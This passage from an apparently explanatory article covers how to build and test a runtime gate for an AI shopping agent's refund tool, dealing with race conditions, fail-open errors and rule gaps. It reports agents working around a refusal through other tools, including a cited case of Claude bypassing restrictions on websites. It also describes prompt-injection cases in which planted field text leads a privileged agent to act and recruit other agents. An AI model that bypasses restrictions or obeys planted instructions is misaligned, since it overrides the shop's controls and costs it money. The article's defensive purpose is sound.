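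In the second of these, the shopper had made a real payment, but the store wrongly treated it as covering the goods in the new order. The researchers returned what they had received and worked with the companies on fixes. The general fix is for the store to confirm with the payment company, before shipping anything, that the payment belongs to this order, covers the full price, and has not been used for an earlier order.

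Rui Wang, one of the researchers, also asked whether a shopper could place a $1 order and a $10 order, then cancel the $1 order and get $10 back. The condition *a* ≤ price(*o*) in the shop's precondition rules this out, but only if the payment service refunds the same order whose price the gate looked up. If the gate checks one order number and the payment service receives another, the customer gets the wrong amount even though both work correctly.

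### Changes between the check and the payment

MITRE's *CWE-367* describes software that checks something and then uses it, although it can change in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose the model requests the refund on order 4417 twice in one reply and the runtime handles both calls at the same time:

| Time | First call | Second call | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
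| 14:06:01 | check: nothing refunded yet | | 0 euros |
| 14:06:02 | | check: nothing refunded yet | 0 euros |
| 14:06:03 | pays 80 euros | | 80 euros |
| 14:06:04 | | pays 80 euros | 160 euros |

Each check was correct when it ran. Shortening the gap between check and payment would make the error rarer, but MITRE notes that this doesn't fix the problem. The system has to lock the record before the check and hold the lock until the payment goes out, so that the order can't change in between.

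A database can do this in one indivisible step, which both checks the limit and reserves the money:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE id = 4417 AND refunded + 80 <= price;
```

If the command changes one row, the runtime may pay. If it changes none, someone has already refunded the order, and the runtime refuses the call. If the payment definitely fails, the runtime reverses the change by subtracting the 80 euros.

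Retries need a second measure, because a timeout doesn't show whether the money moved. The runtime can give each refund a unique number and send it with every attempt. A payment service that supports this returns the earlier result for a repeated number instead of paying again. But the model may also respond to the timeout with a new call, for which the runtime would create a new number. The database command catches a repeated full refund, because the total of 160 euros would exceed the price of 80. It doesn't catch a repeated partial refund of 30 euros, because the total would be only 60. The runtime should therefore block all further refunds on an order while the result of one is unknown.

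Single-use credentials can have the same flaw. The login package `@better-auth/oauth-provider` exchanges a one-time code for an access token. According to a July 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* listing, it looked up the code and deleted it in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both redeem it. A payment service that looks up a refund token and later marks it as used would have the same weakness.

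The order can also change between the approval and the refund. An employee may approve the 250-euro refund for order 4530 one afternoon, and a colleague may send a replacement before the refund runs the next day. A version number on the order protects against this. The approval records the order's current version number, every change to the order raises that number, and the gate rejects the approval if the two numbers differ. Some harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling of the customer's name, would then also require a new approval, unless the developer counts only changes that matter for refunds.

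### Gates that fail open

MITRE's *CWE-636* covers software that falls back to a less secure state when something goes wrong. Designers usually choose this to keep the product working and support costs low. Reddy and colleagues let their airline gates fail open for a similar reason, to avoid blocking valid calls because of bugs in the gate code. That is sensible in an experiment with simulated bookings, but a refund gate that fails open would allow payments whenever the gate has an error.

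Attackers can also cause the error. MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally sends data only to the intended machine. If an attacker overfills its table of machines, the switch may start sending all data to every machine. A refund gate would have a comparable problem if an unusual order number crashed its code and the runtime then ran the refund call anyway.

Missing data can have the same effect as a crash. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* listing includes a June 2026 advisory about OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents. Parts of its connection to the chat program Mattermost could fail open when a message didn't state its channel type. The publishers withdrew the advisory in August because it duplicated another one. The 30-day rule also fails open on missing data if a programmer writes it as a prohibition.

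The fix is to pay only if the gate returns an explicit "allow", and to treat an error, a timeout or a missing answer as a refusal. Uchibeke's design does this by default but lets operators switch to failing open during development or migration, with a note in the log. The shop should check the setting before launch, because an ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal that someone forgot to change it back.

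A drawback of failing closed is that an outage of the order database stops every refund. MITRE advises dividing the system so that one failure doesn't affect everything. While the database is down, the agent could still answer policy questions and queue refund requests for employees.

### Wrong refunds that the rule permits

A gate enforces the rule it has, including the rule's gaps. Uchibeke states plainly that the Open Agent Passport doesn't prevent harm from actions within an agent's authorized scope. The shop's own precondition has a gap of this kind. It requires approval when a single refund exceeds 200 euros, so two refunds of 125 euros on order 4530 would both go through without one. The limits have to apply to the total for the order:

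refunded(*o*) + *a* ≤ price(*o*) ∧ (refunded(*o*) + *a* ≤ 200 ∨ approved(*o*, *a*)),

where refunded(*o*) is the amount the shop has already paid back or reserved. The first 125 euros still pass, but the second request brings the total to 250 and needs an employee.

The policy also has a larger gap: it doesn't require customers to return the goods. Customer 208 could get a refund on every order within 30 days and keep everything, and each call would satisfy the gate. The shop has to change the policy before better code can help, for example by requiring a scan from the returns warehouse before the refund. A monthly limit on refunds per customer would at least bring unusual cases to an employee's attention. Prompt injection can create a similar problem by diverting payments to a known payee.

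### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on the instructions of someone who lacks that authority. In an example from MITRE's entry on check-to-use timing, which doesn't use the term, a program with full administrator rights edits files for ordinary users. It checks that the user may write to a file before opening it, but it identifies the file by name. If the user makes the name point to another file after the check, the program edits that file with its own rights. MITRE adds that any program that can do something its user may not do is a possible target.

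An agent can have more authority than the person instructing it. The shop's runtime may hold a credential for any refund, while the person in the chat isn't authorized to issue one. Prompt injection extends this problem to people who never enter the chat, because text they plant in a document can influence how the agent uses the shop's authority.

CyberScoop also reports separate research by AppOmni, in which a user with few rights wrote instructions into a ServiceNow data field. When an agent working for a user with more rights later read the field, it followed the instructions and recruited other agents with stronger capabilities. The default settings had put agents into teams and let them find one another, and the attack succeeded even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow regarded the behaviour as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni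 recommends human supervision of powerful agents and separate teams for separate functions.

In the shop, a customer could write such an instruction into the "reason for return" field of an order. The customer's agent may have no special rights, but an employee's assistant that later summarizes the day's returns might be able to approve refunds above 200 euros. A gate that checks only whether the employee is allowed to approve refunds would let the call through.

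The general fix is to tie authority to the request, for example with a token for a single refund. For the employee's assistant, the runtime can display the order and amount for the employee to confirm, so that approval comes from a person and not from the returns field. An assistant that only writes summaries shouldn't have a refund tool. The official record of the ServiceNow flaw lists unnecessary privileges as the underlying weakness, although the entry point was an identity problem.

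### Agents that look for another way after a refusal

Unlike an attacker, who adapts to a gate to get the forbidden result, an agent may bypass one while trying to fulfil the customer's request. That request is still in its prompt after a refusal, and another tool may look like a reasonable way to fulfil it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

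The gate should treat a call the same way whether an attacker prompted it or the agent made it on its own, because store credit for a stranger costs the shop the same amount either way. Other safeguards can differ. Against attackers, the shop needs better proof of identity, limits on failed logins and someone to review suspicious accounts. A clearer refusal may be enough to stop an agent acting on its own, if it rules out every kind of payment on the order, including store credit.

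The runtime can also withhold the other payment tools for that order until an employee has looked at the case. This will sometimes delay a customer who was entitled to store credit, so it suits refusals over identity or ownership better than refusals over a missed deadline. Either way, the shop should log every state-changing call that follows a refusal on the same order. If the agent turns to an ungated tool, the developer can see from the log which route the original list missed.

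### Tests for a gate

Tests of the gate should send calls directly to the runtime and the payment service, without a model. A well-behaved model might never request a forbidden refund, and the test would then pass even if the gate didn't exist. The tests should check the payment service's record of money moved, because an error message can appear after the money has gone.

| Test | Correct result |
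|---|---|
| request the refund before authentication, and again after a logout | no payment |
| try to pay out through store credit, the code tool, a second agent and a direct request to the payment service | no payment unless that route's own checks succeed |
| send "authentication succeeded" from the customer's app | the login record doesn't change |
| authenticate customer 208 and request a refund on order 4471 | no payment |
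| request the refund on order 4417 twice in a row | one payment of 80 euros |
| request it twice at the same time | one payment of 80 euros |
| let the payment service time out after paying, then retry | one payment of 80 euros |
| switch off the order database, then the identity service | no payment; the transfer to an employee still works |
| request 125 euros twice on order 4530, without approval | one payment; the second request goes to an employee |
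| make a correct request on order 4417 | 80 euros go to the original card |

The parallel test can pass by luck if the two calls run one after the other. A developer can make the calls overlap by adding a pause between the check and the payment in the test version of the software.

The libssh developers wrote a more thorough test, a copy of which is in the source archive of CentOS, a Linux operating system. Their program tries every type of message in both roles and in every combination of session states, and checks the filter's result against the expected one. The shop can do the same for `issue_refund`. The original precondition has eight yes-or-no parts, counting approval separately, so there are at most 256 combinations. The gate should allow only the three in which the amount is within the limit, has approval, or both, and the other six parts all hold. A program can test every combination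 on every route whenever someone changes the gate.

Tests of permitted calls matter as much as tests of forbidden ones. Two months after the libssh repair, a patch in The Mail Archive corrected the new filter, which had been blocking a legitimate message that a server may send when it asks for new encryption keys, and added a test for that message. The shop should likewise add a test for each valid refund the gate blocked, and rerun all the tests when the agent gets a new tool, because the tool may give it another way to move money.
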